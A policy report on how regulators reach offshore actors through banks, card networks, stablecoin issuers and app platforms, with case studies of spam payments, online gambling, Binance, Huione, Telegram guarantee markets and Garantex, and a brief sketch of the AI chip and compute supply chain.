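# Enforcing rules on offshore actors through intermediaries: crypto and AI compute

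## How regulators reach actors abroad through the firms they depend on

Intermediary enforcement means stopping a wrongdoer through the firms that supply it. A regulator that cannot arrest, fine or close down a business in another country may still have power over the bank that moves the business's money, the app store that distributes its software or the company that makes its equipment. Governments now use this method in two young industries, crypto and artificial intelligence. Crypto exchanges and payment services can serve the whole world from wherever the rules are lightest. In AI, the United States tries to keep advanced chips, and the computing they provide, away from certain foreign users. An intermediary here is a firm that supplies something the target needs (payment, custody, distribution, chips, computing) and can withhold it. An offshore actor is a person, company or service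 outside the regulator's territory and usually outside its practical reach.

Even a successful prosecution may not stop the activity. Jay Cohen co-founded World Sports Exchange, a bookmaker with an Antiguan licence that took bets from Americans by telephone and over the internet. In 1998 US prosecutors charged Cohen under the Wire Act, a 1961 law against interstate and international sports betting by wire. Cohen flew home to fight the case, lost, and spent two years in jail. The company kept taking bets throughout and was still trading nearly a decade after the charges (Laffey 2008, *Risky Business*). Laffey thinks Cohen's main mistake was coming back. Most operators in that position stay away, and a fine has little effect on a company with no assets in the country that imposes it.

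### When a third party makes a good enforcer

The standard theory is forty years old. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but could prevent it. "Gatekeeper liability" was Kraakman's name for penalties on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. The model cases were accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, since few large frauds get far without an audit or a legal opinion. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, carried the theory over to the internet and set out Kraakman's four conditions for using it:

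1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoer deters it.
2. Intermediaries have too little private reason to refuse the wrongdoer on their own.
3. Intermediaries can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other suppliers the wrongdoer could find.
4. Legal rules can get intermediaries to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

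Offshore actors meet the condition about penalties almost by definition. Most of the difficulty is with reliability, because one supplier's refusal has little effect if another agrees to serve the actor. Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, such as honest customers who face delays and questions because a few others are dishonest.

That cost depends on the job the law gives the intermediary. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on some simple test, from chaperones, who know a client well enough to watch and influence what it does, and from whistleblowers, who report it. A bank checking customers against a sanctions list acts as a bouncer, while a cloud company that must work out what its customer is really doing acts as a chaperone, which takes far more staff and judgement.

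There are good reasons to doubt this approach. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) points out that gatekeeper liability only supplements penalties on the people and companies at fault, so its defenders must show that combining the two deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, which is hard to do. That objection concerns corporate wrongdoing in general, and it loses much of its force where regulators cannot penalize the wrongdoer directly. It still has some force, because arresting an executive in transit, as US authorities did twice in the summer of 2006, inconveniences far fewer bystanders than a payment ban. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010), drawing on the legal scholar Jody Freeman, adds the concern about accountability that private gatekeepers take on public work without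 the norms of public service that usually go with it.

Sometimes no intermediary is in a position to stop the activity. In 2005 the film studios won a Supreme Court case against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software. Zittrain judged that Grokster's defeat had no practical effect on the spread or use of such software, because the newest file-sharing networks often had no central site or service to shut down.

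### The tools, and whom each one binds

Designation means placing a person, firm or wallet address on a sanctions list. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs most US sanctions, keeps the main US list. US persons must block any property they hold that belongs to a listed target, and may not deal with the target. US persons include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, US companies and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the country. These duties don't apply to a foreign crypto exchange with no American business, which leaves a large gap when the target does its business abroad.

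Secondary sanctions penalise foreign firms for dealing with a sanctioned party even where no US person takes part. Strictly speaking, they do not bind those firms. A bank in Dubai can go on serving the target, but the United States can then designate the bank or cut off its access to dollars. The United States usually applies this pressure through correspondent accounts, which foreign banks hold at US banks to reach the dollar system. The Treasury can forbid US banks to keep such accounts for a particular foreign institution. The order binds only the US banks, but the foreign one suffers because few customers want a bank that cannot handle dollars. Some scholars argue, however, that using a chokepoint too often drives its targets to build alternatives.

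A licensing rule binds any firm that wants to serve a territory lawfully, wherever its head office is. The regulator controls lawful access to the market, which gives it a lot of leverage over a company that wants to serve customers there openly but little over one that never applies. Licences often require firms to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, and often who owns it, before the firm serves it. The other tools depend heavily on these checks, since a bank cannot refuse a listed person it does not recognise.

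Export controls require a licence to send listed goods or technology to certain places or users. They bind the exporter, but the American rules still apply to goods after export, so a distributor in a third country may need US permission to resell a controlled chip. The American rules also cover some foreign-made products because they were made using American technology. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign parties to whom no one may send controlled goods without a licence. Diversion means moving controlled goods from a declared, permitted destination to a forbidden one.

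Officials can also ask intermediaries to cooperate without ordering them to. According to Laffey, from 2003 the US Department of Justice pressed card issuers to refuse gambling payments and wrote to media companies urging them to drop gambling adverts. Citibank and American Express withdrew, partly because customers kept disputing the charges. Yahoo and Google stopped taking the adverts, but some other media firms ignored the letters. Such requests aren't binding, and they work best on firms that have something to fear from the official making them.

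### Closing the spammers' bank accounts

Two studies of spam provide unusually good measurements of what happens when intermediaries act. Around 2010, most commercially significant spam advertised pills, fake luxury goods or pirated software. Spammers earned commissions by advertising for "affiliate programmes", which ran the online shops, took the payments and arranged delivery.

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the weakest link in this trade. They collected nearly a billion spam links over three months, traced the domain names and servers behind them, and bought goods from the shops. For each service the sellers relied on, they assessed how much spam a shutdown would affect and how easily the sellers could recover. Domain names were easy to replace. Although a single Russian registrar had handled almost 40% of them, a new name could cost under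 a dollar. Servers could be rented from about $30 a month. Banks were harder to replace, because the 76 purchases with usable payment records went through only 13 banks, and three of those handled payment for over 95% of the goods that the spam advertised. The researchers could find no middleman willing to set up a replacement account in under five days. Over another four months of purchases, many sellers moved to other banks, but only one of those banks was not already in the data. Payment was therefore a chokepoint, meaning a service with so few suppliers that losing them stops or sharply slows the activity.

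The three main banks were in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts, so the intermediaries were offshore as well. Levchenko and colleagues expected direct pressure on these banks to be slow, and doubted that the sales broke local law. They proposed instead that the American banks that issue the buyers' cards refuse to settle certain kinds of transaction with blacklisted banks.

Brand owners, card companies and a White House official responsible for intellectual property worked out a variation on that. In a card payment, money passes from the buyer's bank through a network such as Visa to the seller's bank, which must by contract follow the network's rules. Under the new procedure, a brand owner would make a test purchase and send the evidence to the network. The network would identify the seller's bank and demand that it act or face fines and, eventually, exclusion. In 2011 Visa also tightened its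 rules on high-risk sellers. The card networks thus used private contracts to reach banks in Mauritius and Georgia over which American regulators had no authority.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, measured the result. Over two years, they followed 40 affiliate programmes, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling software, through 429 successful purchases and 30 banks. They also obtained records of roughly 170 complaints. With few exceptions, a seller's account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened on the next purchases after an account became inactive, calculated from the study's counts.

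| What followed | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Sales through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints forced the drug sellers to change banks but had little other effect visible in these figures. The share that stopped selling was, if anything, lower than among accounts that drew no complaints. Changing banks was still expensive, since banks that take risky sellers commonly withhold 10% of revenue for three to six months, and a seller who lost an account could forfeit more than $1 million.

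The outcome for software was different. Sixteen accounts are too few to be strong evidence, but the sellers' own messages support the same conclusion. One programme told its affiliates in November 2011 that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A forum post soon afterwards reported that every such programme had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the persistence of one large manufacturer, which pursued all the software programmes at once and then each new account they opened, until even banks that specialised in risky trade had no reason to take them on.

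The surviving sellers adapted. Two software programmes kept their banks by dropping the complaining manufacturer's products, since only a brand's owner had standing to complain. Drug sellers replaced brand names with generic ones and began to process sales under false business categories. The share of drug transactions with the wrong category rose from about a tenth when the study began to close to 70% in its last two months. Some sellers asked new customers for identity documents to keep out test buyers, and one affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders now went through. The study's test purchases end in mid-2012 and cover only Visa, so they cannot show whether the software trade stayed closed.

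### Online gambling after 2006

Congress had already tried the same idea in the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006, which required banks and card companies to block payments to offshore gambling sites. *Gambling Sites Folding U.S. Hand* (Mark, 2006) reports an estimated 2,300 such sites. An online bet needs a gambler, a casino, an internet provider and a payment processor. According to the *Internet Gambling Briefing* (2012) from the campaign group Stop Predatory Gambling, Congress targeted payments because the casinos were outside US jurisdiction, policing gamblers raised privacy problems and took scarce resources, and making internet providers block sites raised free speech problems. In the Act's findings, preserved in the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on Funding of Unlawful Internet Gambling*, Congress called traditional law enforcement mechanisms "often inadequate" for policing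 online gambling.

It hit fourteen firms very hard. They served American gamblers but were listed on the London Stock Exchange, and a listed company could not openly defy Congress. The gambling operators among them left the US market. PartyGaming, the largest, lost 58% of its value in a day, and according to Laffey, the whole group's value fell from £9.5 billion to about £3 billion in a year. Neteller, an online wallet that many gamblers used, cut off 640,701 American account holders from gambling sites, according to Gambling and the Law's *A Surge in the War of Intimidation*. US traffic to gambling sites fell by 27% in the first month.

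Privately owned rivals then took much of the business. American traffic to PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and UltimateBet had risen sharply by June 2007. Absolute Poker announced that Congress had no control over its payment transactions. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in charges unsealed in April 2011 that PokerStars, Full Tilt and Absolute Poker had tricked banks by disguising gamblers' money as payments to hundreds of non-existent shops for goods such as jewellery and golf balls. PokerStars later settled the government's civil case without admitting wrongdoing. A payment processor who had worked with all three companies pleaded guilty to money laundering, fraud and gambling offences (U.S. Department of Justice, 2012).

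Batt (2021) quotes the gambling lawyer Behnam Dayanim as saying that the Act did not "even substantially diminish illegal online gambling", and Batt dates the real interruption to the 2011 charges. The 27% fall suggests that Dayanim's assessment is a little harsh, at least for the first weeks. But the payment rule mainly removed the companies with a stock-market listing to protect. It took a criminal case to get PokerStars and Full Tilt to agree with the U.S. Department of Justice to stop accepting deposits from American players, and the agreement still let them serve players elsewhere.

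### Where the firms sit in crypto and AI

Some of the software pirates who lost their card accounts tried Bitcoin, but all the accounts McCoy and colleagues had heard suggested that it did not keep them in business. Too few customers used Bitcoin in 2012. Crypto has since become a large payment system, and parts of it work without any intermediary.

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. A wallet is the software or device that holds the secret keys to an address on that ledger. Whoever has the keys can send the coins without any company's approval. People use companies when they want convenience or ordinary money. An exchange swaps crypto for currency or for other crypto and usually holds its customers' coins, so it can block a customer much as a bank can. A stablecoin is a token meant to hold the value of a currency, usually the dollar. The company that issues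 it keeps reserves and in many cases can freeze an address, which stops its tokens there from moving. A mixer pools many users' crypto so that an observer cannot easily match withdrawals to deposits. Some mixers are ordinary businesses, and others are smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that run when users call them. In some cases, no one can change or stop these programs.

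The AI supply chain starts with companies, above all Nvidia, that design the processors used to train and run large models. Contract manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan make the chips, and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build them into machines for data centres. Cloud providers buy those machines and rent out remote access, so customers use the chips over a network without taking possession of them. Model developers buy or rent computing to train their models. Some keep a model on servers they control and sell access through accounts they can close. Others publish a model's parameters, known as open weights, for anyone to download, and cannot recall them. A competitor can also copy some of a hosted model's ability by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Chips can be inspected when they are shipped across a border, but rented computing does not pass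 through customs, and no supplier can cut off access to a model that a user has already downloaded.

### Five questions for comparing cases

Kraakman's conditions and the two precedents suggest what to ask of each case in crypto and AI.

1. **Can any firm stop the activity?** Three banks could have halted most spam sales for a while in 2010. No company could have done the same to file-sharing after Grokster.
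2. **Can the law reach that firm?** A contract may do where a statute cannot, as it did with Visa's member banks.
3. **Can the firm see the target?** A bank that believes it is handling golf-ball sales has nothing to refuse.
4. **Does it gain or lose by complying?** A low-risk shop might pay under 2% of its revenue for card processing and a high-risk seller 10% or more, so a bank that turned the seller away gave up good money until the fines outweighed it.
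5. **How fast can the target replace it?** A spammer could replace a suspended domain name within minutes, while a new bank could take weeks.

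## Banks: cutting Binance and Huione Group off from the dollar

A crypto exchange can last longer without a bank than a pill seller could without a card account, because it needs banks mainly so that customers can deposit and withdraw pounds or dollars. Regulators used this dependence against Binance, the world's largest exchange, which wanted ordinary customers in rich countries, and Huione Group, a Cambodian payments conglomerate that US officials accuse of laundering money for scammers and North Korean hackers.

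### Binance runs short of banks

Changpeng Zhao founded Binance in 2017 and for years declined to say where its headquarters was. That left regulators with no obvious home authority to complain to, but the firms moving its customers' money were all in known locations. In June 2021 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority warned that Binance's UK company had no permission to carry on regulated business there. Within weeks Barclays and Santander stopped their British customers' payments to the exchange, and HSBC blocked card payments in August. Clear Junction, a London payments firm that had handled pound and euro transfers for Binance, also stopped working with it. Binance had replaced Clear Junction with Paysafe by early 2022, but lost Paysafe in May 2023.

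The same month, a payment provider in Australia cut off Binance's Australian dollar transfers. In the United States, Signature Bank had already told exchanges that it would no longer handle their customers' transfers below $100,000, and Binance suspended dollar bank transfers in February 2023. Later that year, Mastercard ended its Binance-branded cards in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Bahrain, and Visa stopped issuing new ones in Europe. Some governments later put pressure on app stores too.

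None of this came close to closing the exchange. At the end of 2023 Binance handled about half of all trading on the largest exchanges, $18.4 trillion out of $35.2 trillion, according to CoinGecko figures cited by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). The withdrawals hurt the company by making it harder for customers to deposit ordinary money, but they could still buy coins elsewhere and transfer them to Binance.

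### Why it settled

On 21 November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to US charges of transmitting money without a licence, failing to run a proper anti-money-laundering programme and breaking sanctions law. It agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. Zhao also pleaded guilty, resigned as chief executive, paid a $50 million fine and later received a four-month prison sentence. The company accepted two outside monitors, one reporting to the Justice Department for three years and the other to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) for five. It also promised to keep proper customer records and report suspicious activity. Investigators had found, among other dealings, more than $250 million in transactions for Hydra Market, a Russian site that sold drugs and stolen card details.

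The settlement required Binance to leave the American market completely, apart from a separate affiliate called Binance.US. Keeping its American customers therefore can't explain why a company with no declared home gave in, even though US prosecutors put its profit from them at about $1.6 billion between 2017 and 2022.

Access to dollars explains more of Binance's decision to plead guilty. Binance could run much of its trading on stablecoins, but customers still had to get money in and out, and it had spent two years losing partners as payment firms grew nervous. A conviction after a trial, or sanctions, would have frightened off many of those that remained. The guilty plea let Binance keep trading outside the United States, with a known penalty and no continuing threat to the companies that dealt with it.

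Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he flew to Seattle to plead guilty. Jay Cohen had done something similar in 1998 and received a longer sentence. Like the owners of the gambling companies listed in London, Zhao had a fortune and a business that could be worth far more in the open than in hiding. The bank withdrawals probably made staying outside the law less attractive, and the criminal case then forced him to decide. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much each influenced him.

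### What the plea changed

ICIJ tested whether Binance had stopped serving criminals. Its reporters took three wallet addresses from a Huione financial report and followed payments in USDT, a dollar stablecoin issued by Tether, to more than 35,000 customer deposit addresses at Binance and a rival exchange, OKX. Between July 2024 and July 2025, while both monitors were in place, at least $408 million went from Huione to Binance accounts. That is over $1 million a day, and the pace barely changed after the US government named Huione as a money laundering concern in May 2025. In February 2025, OKX pleaded guilty to running an illegal money transmitter. It then received at least $226 million from Huione.

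These are minimum figures, because Huione used more than three addresses, and they don't show that every recipient was a criminal. Binance replied that crypto technology does not let it block incoming deposits and that it investigates users who deal with the service. Exchanges can't block deposits, but they can refuse to release the money once it arrives. Binance gave ICIJ no details about whether it had frozen funds or closed accounts. OKX said it had restricted some accounts before May, and it paused all dealings with Huione in October, after ICIJ sent it detailed questions. John Griffin, a finance researcher at the University of Texas, pointed to the exchanges' financial incentive, since they depend on transaction fees, including those paid by criminals.

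Meanwhile, pressure from Washington was easing. US regulators dropped their civil suit against Binance, and the Justice Department said it would pursue criminals who used crypto platforms, but not the platforms for their users' actions. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the department was discussing whether to end its monitorship of Binance early. In October President Trump pardoned Zhao, and the White House press secretary said the previous administration's "war on crypto" was over. Within two years of the plea, the government had reversed its policy toward the whole industry, which limited how demanding a monitor reporting to it could be.

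### Section 311, step by step

Huione had no American business to protect. Its crypto arm's user agreement barred people in the United States, and its three US registrations as a money services business led FinCEN to no actual office, only to an address in Phnom Penh and a mail-forwarding service in Denver. FinCEN turned to Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 law that lets the Treasury act on American banks in order to isolate a foreign one. FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025) sets out how the procedure went:

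1. **The finding.** After consulting the Secretary of State and the Attorney General, the Treasury concludes that there are reasonable grounds to call a foreign institution "of primary money laundering concern". It needs no conviction. FinCEN announced this finding about Huione on 1 May 2025.
2. **The proposed rule.** FinCEN chooses among five "special measures". Four make US institutions collect or report information. The fifth restricts or bans correspondent accounts, and FinCEN proposed a ban on 5 May, with 30 days for comment.
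3. **The final rule.** FinCEN answers the comments and decides. It published the ban on 16 October 2025, effective from 17 November.
4. **The banks' duty.** US banks, brokers and funds may not keep a correspondent account for Huione. They must also take reasonable steps to stop Huione's payments from passing through the accounts of other foreign banks, and warn any foreign bank they have reason to believe serves it. A foreign bank that ignores the warning can lose its own account.

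Huione Pay, the group's payments company, replied through a law firm that it was independent of the group and had hired a US consulting firm to help fix its compliance problems. FinCEN gave it 14 extra days, then refused more, citing among other things the volume of laundering and the group's record of obfuscation. FinCEN also rejected the claim of independence, for which Huione Pay had offered no evidence.

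FinCEN calculated that Huione received at least $4 billion in illicit proceeds between August 2021 and January 2025. It traced about $37 million of that to North Korean thefts, at least $36 million to crypto investment scams and about $300 million to other online scams. These categories add up to less than a tenth of the total, so outsiders cannot check the analysis behind most of the $4 billion in the same detail.

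The same document shows the rule's weak point, which is that Huione had no dollar accounts at US banks to close. It reached dollars through "nested" accounts, by banking with a foreign institution that had its own access to the American system. A US bank sees only the payment order. FinCEN expected banks to screen for orders that named Huione or referred to it in some detectable way, but a bank can't easily refuse a payment that carries another company's name. Much of the business was also in USDT, outside the banks. The tracing firm Global Ledger counted more than $10 billion of USDT transactions involving Huione wallets between 1 May and 17 June 2025, just after the finding.

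### Huione Pay becomes H-Pay

Cambodia's central bank had reportedly revoked Huione Pay's licence in March 2025, before the United States acted. FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026) reports that a company called H-Pay got a Cambodian licence in June 2025, and that by November its signs had replaced Huione Pay's at the headquarters and several branches. When a journalist rang a Huione Pay hotline, the person who answered recommended H-Pay's app.

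In the first round of comments, one commenter suggested that the rule cover any successor company. FinCEN replied in October 2025 that this was unnecessary because the rule already covered any part of the group that a bank had reason to recognise. Eight months later it proposed to add H-Pay by name and, as the commenter had suggested, "any successor entity". By then the Cambodian central bank had reportedly revoked H-Pay's licence as well, and FinCEN expected another company to take its place. It lacked data on how often this would happen, so it assumed a 50% chance each year when estimating the cost to banks.

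The pressure had some effect. H-Pay suffered a bank run, and in December 2025 customers found a note on its headquarters door about a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan" for their deposits. The timing fits the dollar ban, which had taken effect a few weeks earlier. It also fits the sanctions that the United States and Britain imposed in October on Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that has been accused of running scam compounds and has denied wrongdoing. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans*, Prince Group used Huione to move and pool money from scams. On 23 June 2026, the day of the H-Pay proposal, the FBI seized some of Huione's infrastructure.

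### Telegram bans a market, and the merchants move

Huione's best-known business was a marketplace called Huione Guarantee, later renamed Haowang Guarantee. It ran through groups on the messaging app Telegram, where thousands of merchants sold stolen personal data, fake investment sites and money-laundering services. Some sold the kind of electric shackles used to hold trafficked workers in scam compounds. The marketplace held the buyer's payment until the merchant delivered, and merchants posted security deposits, up to 70,000 USDT for the larger launderers. It described itself as an e-commerce platform that took no part in its customers' business.

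In RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, Tom Robinson, co-founder of the tracing firm Elliptic, puts its lifetime turnover at $31 billion or more. A rival firm, Chainalysis, counted at least $49 billion. The gap suggests that all these figures are imprecise, but by either count it was far larger than any earlier illicit online market.

Section 311 placed no duty on Telegram, but on 13 May 2025, less than two weeks after the finding, Telegram removed the marketplace's channels and those of a competitor, Xinbi Guarantee. Elliptic said its research led directly to the bans, while *Wired* reported that its own questions seemed to have prompted them, as Lawfare noted at the time. FinCEN's finding may have helped by making the channels harder to defend. Huione then announced that the marketplace was closing.

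TRM Labs' *How Telegram's Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* measured the money arriving at each service in the following weeks:

| Service | Change in daily incoming money |
|---|---|
| Huione Guarantee | From $30 million to $40 million, then back to $30 million |
| Tudou Guarantee, part-owned by Huione | Up nearly 70-fold |
| Xinbi Guarantee | Up almost 90% |
| Huione Pay | Up 50%, then settled about 10% above its old level |

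The ban made no lasting difference to Huione Guarantee's daily total. TRM Labs emphasises that this ended at half its 2024 peak of $60 million, but it had already fallen to $30 million before the ban. Huione kept its best merchants in private rooms under a new Telegram name and sent the rest to Tudou, in which it had bought a 30% stake the previous December. Many kept using the same wallets. A month after the ban, Elliptic found no lasting fall in the trade as a whole, according to CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban*.

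Telegram could have banned each new channel as it appeared, just as brand owners had made card accounts useless to the software pirates by complaining about each new one as it opened. It could see the new channels as easily as anyone, but it chose to stop enforcing the ban. When asked why Xinbi was still there, Telegram said it no longer prohibited guarantee markets because they gave Chinese users a way around capital controls. Robinson thinks this is nonsense, since the markets serve scammers almost exclusively. He sells the kind of tracing that a crackdown would need, but what is sold on the markets tends to support his view. *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a *Wired* report that Tudou and Xinbi together handled close to $2 billion a month around the end of 2025.

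### The trade in 2026

Tudou closed in early 2026, after handling $14.6 billion, but no bank or app forced it to. Cambodian and Chinese police had arrested Chen Zhi, the chairman of Prince Group, on 6 January, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops* reports that Elliptic linked the closure to the sanctions and arrests around that group. In April Cambodia extradited Huione's chairman, Li Xiong, to China, where authorities describe Li as a pivotal figure in Chen's alleged criminal enterprise. The arrests became possible when China, which had much more influence in Phnom Penh than the United States did, decided it wanted them.

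Xinbi then became the largest market, with over half a million users and handling about $35 million a day. That is roughly $1 billion a month, about half of what Tudou and Xinbi had handled together. The trade may have shrunk when Tudou closed, or some of it may have moved to smaller markets that nobody had measured.

Britain sanctioned Xinbi in March 2026, and the United States followed on 9 September. US Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* says that criminals had moved to Xinbi from Huione after FinCEN's action, and that Xinbi had been preparing its own move since about June 2025 by shifting merchants to another messaging app, SafeW. The Treasury also sanctioned SafeW's Singapore developer. A US court authorised the seizure of Xinbi's Telegram channels, and the government, with Tether's help, took $52.8 million from 52 wallets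 (Reddick 2026, *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*), which is about a day and a half of Xinbi's turnover.

Xinbi's main channel went offline the same day, and Telegram banned Xinbi, according to TRM Labs' *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces*. Xinbi's administrators condemned Tether and told users they would switch to a stablecoin that is harder to seize. Robinson expected them to try to relaunch but find it very difficult under sanctions.

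A closure threatens vendors less than it threatens the marketplaces. Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group's Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026) profiles a vendor that advertised on both Xinbi and another market, Dabai Guarantee. Vendors were also buying Telegram usernames and anonymous phone numbers in bulk, so they could easily replace a lost account.

### Lawful customers

These measures also affected people who had done nothing wrong. Banks stopped British savers' payments to Binance, although the savers could legally own bitcoin. H-Pay's depositors presumably included shopkeepers as well as launderers. The general complaint is that a bank facing heavy penalties for serving one bad customer will drop a whole category of customers, a practice usually called "de-risking", because checking each one costs more than the accounts earn.

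Regulators say they do not ask banks to do this. In January 2023 the three main US bank regulators said banks were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving any class of customer. FinCEN defended the Huione rule on narrower grounds, arguing that Huione carried a tiny share of the region's payments and could still do lawful business in other currencies. It estimated that the rule would create work for only about 129 US institutions. FinCEN also rejected a proposal to cover every company under Huione's direct or indirect control, because banks would too often have identified the wrong firms.

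There is good evidence that banks do retreat. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that the number of active correspondent banks had fallen by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, and had fallen further in countries with weak controls on illicit finance. Low profits drove some of the decline, so enforcement can't explain all of it. The evidence on crypto firms is more direct but harder to interpret. A lawsuit uncovered letters from 2022 and 2023 in which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of those three regulators, asked banks to pause crypto activities. Crypto companies called this proof of a campaign to cut them off, but many of the letters concerned products the banks wanted to offer, not accounts for crypto firms.

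The proposed successor clause would make the problem worse. A bank can easily add "Huione" and "H-Pay" to its screening software, but it has to work out whether a new payments firm in Phnom Penh is Huione under another name. The safest course is to refuse all such firms. FinCEN conceded that it could not rule out a significant burden on banks, because nobody knows how many successors there will be. The US Treasury still described the clause as a proposal in September 2026. The following month, FinCEN withdrew two older proposals on how financial institutions handle crypto after commenters warned of a chilling effect, according to PYMNTS's *FinCEN Kills Proposed Crypto Rules After Commenters Warn of Chilling Effect* (2026).

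## Garantex: a sanctioned exchange that reopened under another name

Garantex, a crypto exchange run from Moscow, had a replacement registered three months before the United States shut it down, whereas Huione's payments company changed its name after the United States had acted against it. Garantex's customers moved to a new exchange in Kyrgyzstan and a new rouble token that the old exchange's stablecoin supplier could not freeze. The United States, the EU and Britain have since sanctioned the new exchange, the token and finally the payment network behind them. The case tests how far regulators can follow a target that has a government's support.

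### Three years on the sanctions list

Garantex was registered in Estonia, but its founders moved the business to Moscow's Federation Tower in 2019. Estonia revoked its licence in February 2022 because of serious gaps in its money-laundering controls, and OFAC sanctioned it on 5 April. According to TRM Labs' *Garantex, Grinex, and the A7A5 Token*, OFAC did so over more than $100 million in illicit transactions, including payments to the ransomware gangs Conti, LockBit and Ryuk and money from Hydra, the drug market that also used Binance. Britain imposed restrictions the same year. The EU followed in February 2025, according to *Countering the use of crypto-assets to circumvent sanctions against Russia*, a 2026 review from the Polish Institute of International Affairs.

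Losing its Estonian licence did Garantex little harm, because it had left Estonia three years earlier. The US designation was more serious because American exchanges now had to refuse Garantex, though they could only do so if they recognised it. Axios' *U.S. seizes Russian crypto exchange popular with cybercriminals* (2025) reports that US prosecutors allege Garantex's operators redesigned the exchange in 2023 to get round the sanctions. They allegedly moved its working wallets to new addresses every day, so that lists of known addresses were soon out of date and some American firms dealt with Garantex without realising it.

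Russian customers and banks had no duty to follow OFAC's list. Garantex had some idea who its customers were. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Garantex Cryptocurrency Exchange Disrupted in International Operation*, the exchange had linked co-founder Aleksandr Mira Serda's identity documents to his account, but when Russian police asked about the account, it falsely replied that the account was unverified.

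The department says Garantex processed at least $96 billion in crypto between April 2019 and its closure. TRM Labs calculates that, after its designation, Garantex accounted for more than 70% of the crypto going to and from sanctioned entities and jurisdictions. The share is high partly because few large exchanges were under sanctions, but Garantex could hardly have reached it if the designation had severely damaged its business.

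### What Tether's freeze contributed

On 6 March 2025 Garantex announced that it was suspending all services, including withdrawals, and that Tether had blocked wallets holding more than 2.5 billion roubles (about $28 million). Interfax-Ukraine reported that a US Secret Service seizure notice appeared on the exchange's website only later. The United States seized three web domains, and German and Finnish authorities seized the servers. The Justice Department said that over $26 million had been frozen, probably mostly the same money Garantex had reported. Investigators had already obtained copies of Garantex's servers, including customer and accounting records, which may be how they kept track of wallets that changed daily.

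The frozen sum was about 0.03% of everything Garantex had handled, but it mattered because an exchange pays withdrawals from a working balance that is small compared with its turnover, and Garantex could not pay them with frozen tokens. The exchange could replace a web domain cheaply, as the spammers had done, but Tether could disable money that Garantex already held, wherever its staff and servers were. The freeze and the seizures came so close together that nobody can say how long the freeze alone would have kept the exchange shut.

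The Justice Department thanked Tether and Elliptic for their help. It also charged Aleksej Besciokov, whom it describes as Garantex's main technical administrator, and Mira Serda with conspiracy to launder money. Both are presumed innocent unless convicted. Police in India reportedly arrested Besciokov soon afterwards, according to a digest from the law firm Willkie (2025).

### Grinex and the rouble token

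Kyrgyz government records show that someone with no known history in the exchange business set up a company called Grinex in December 2024. In the days after the seizure, Telegram channels linked to Garantex began to advertise Grinex as a "new platform with familiar functionality". Grinex copied Garantex's interface and worked to bring over its customers. Meer, another exchange with the same trading screen, had also registered its website that December. A new exchange would not have looked odd in Kyrgyzstan, which had passed a licensing law for crypto firms in January 2022 and had issued 126 licences by October 2024.

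The new exchange relied on A7A5, a new stablecoin whose value follows the rouble. The Kyrgyz company Old Vector issues it, but it originated with A7, a Russian cross-border payments firm. A7's owners are Promsvyazbank (PSB), a state bank that serves Russia's defence industry and was already under Western sanctions, and Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman whom a Moldovan court convicted of fraud in absentia in 2023. When PSB launched A7 in late 2024, it said Russian companies could use it to pay for supplies in China without SWIFT, the messaging system that most international banks use, according to a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail, *Transfers with rouble backed crypto coin pass 40 billion after July spike* (2025). Vladimir Putin attended the opening of A7's new headquarters.

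Grinex compensated customers whose money was stuck by crediting them with A7A5 tokens worth as much as their frozen balances, which they could trade or redeem on the new exchange. A customer who had lost dollars therefore received a claim on roubles, which was fairly useful to someone in Russia but much less useful to anyone else. The scheme also brought Garantex's customers to Grinex and gave A7A5 its early users. It isn't clear who supplied the roubles or how many customers cashed out in full.

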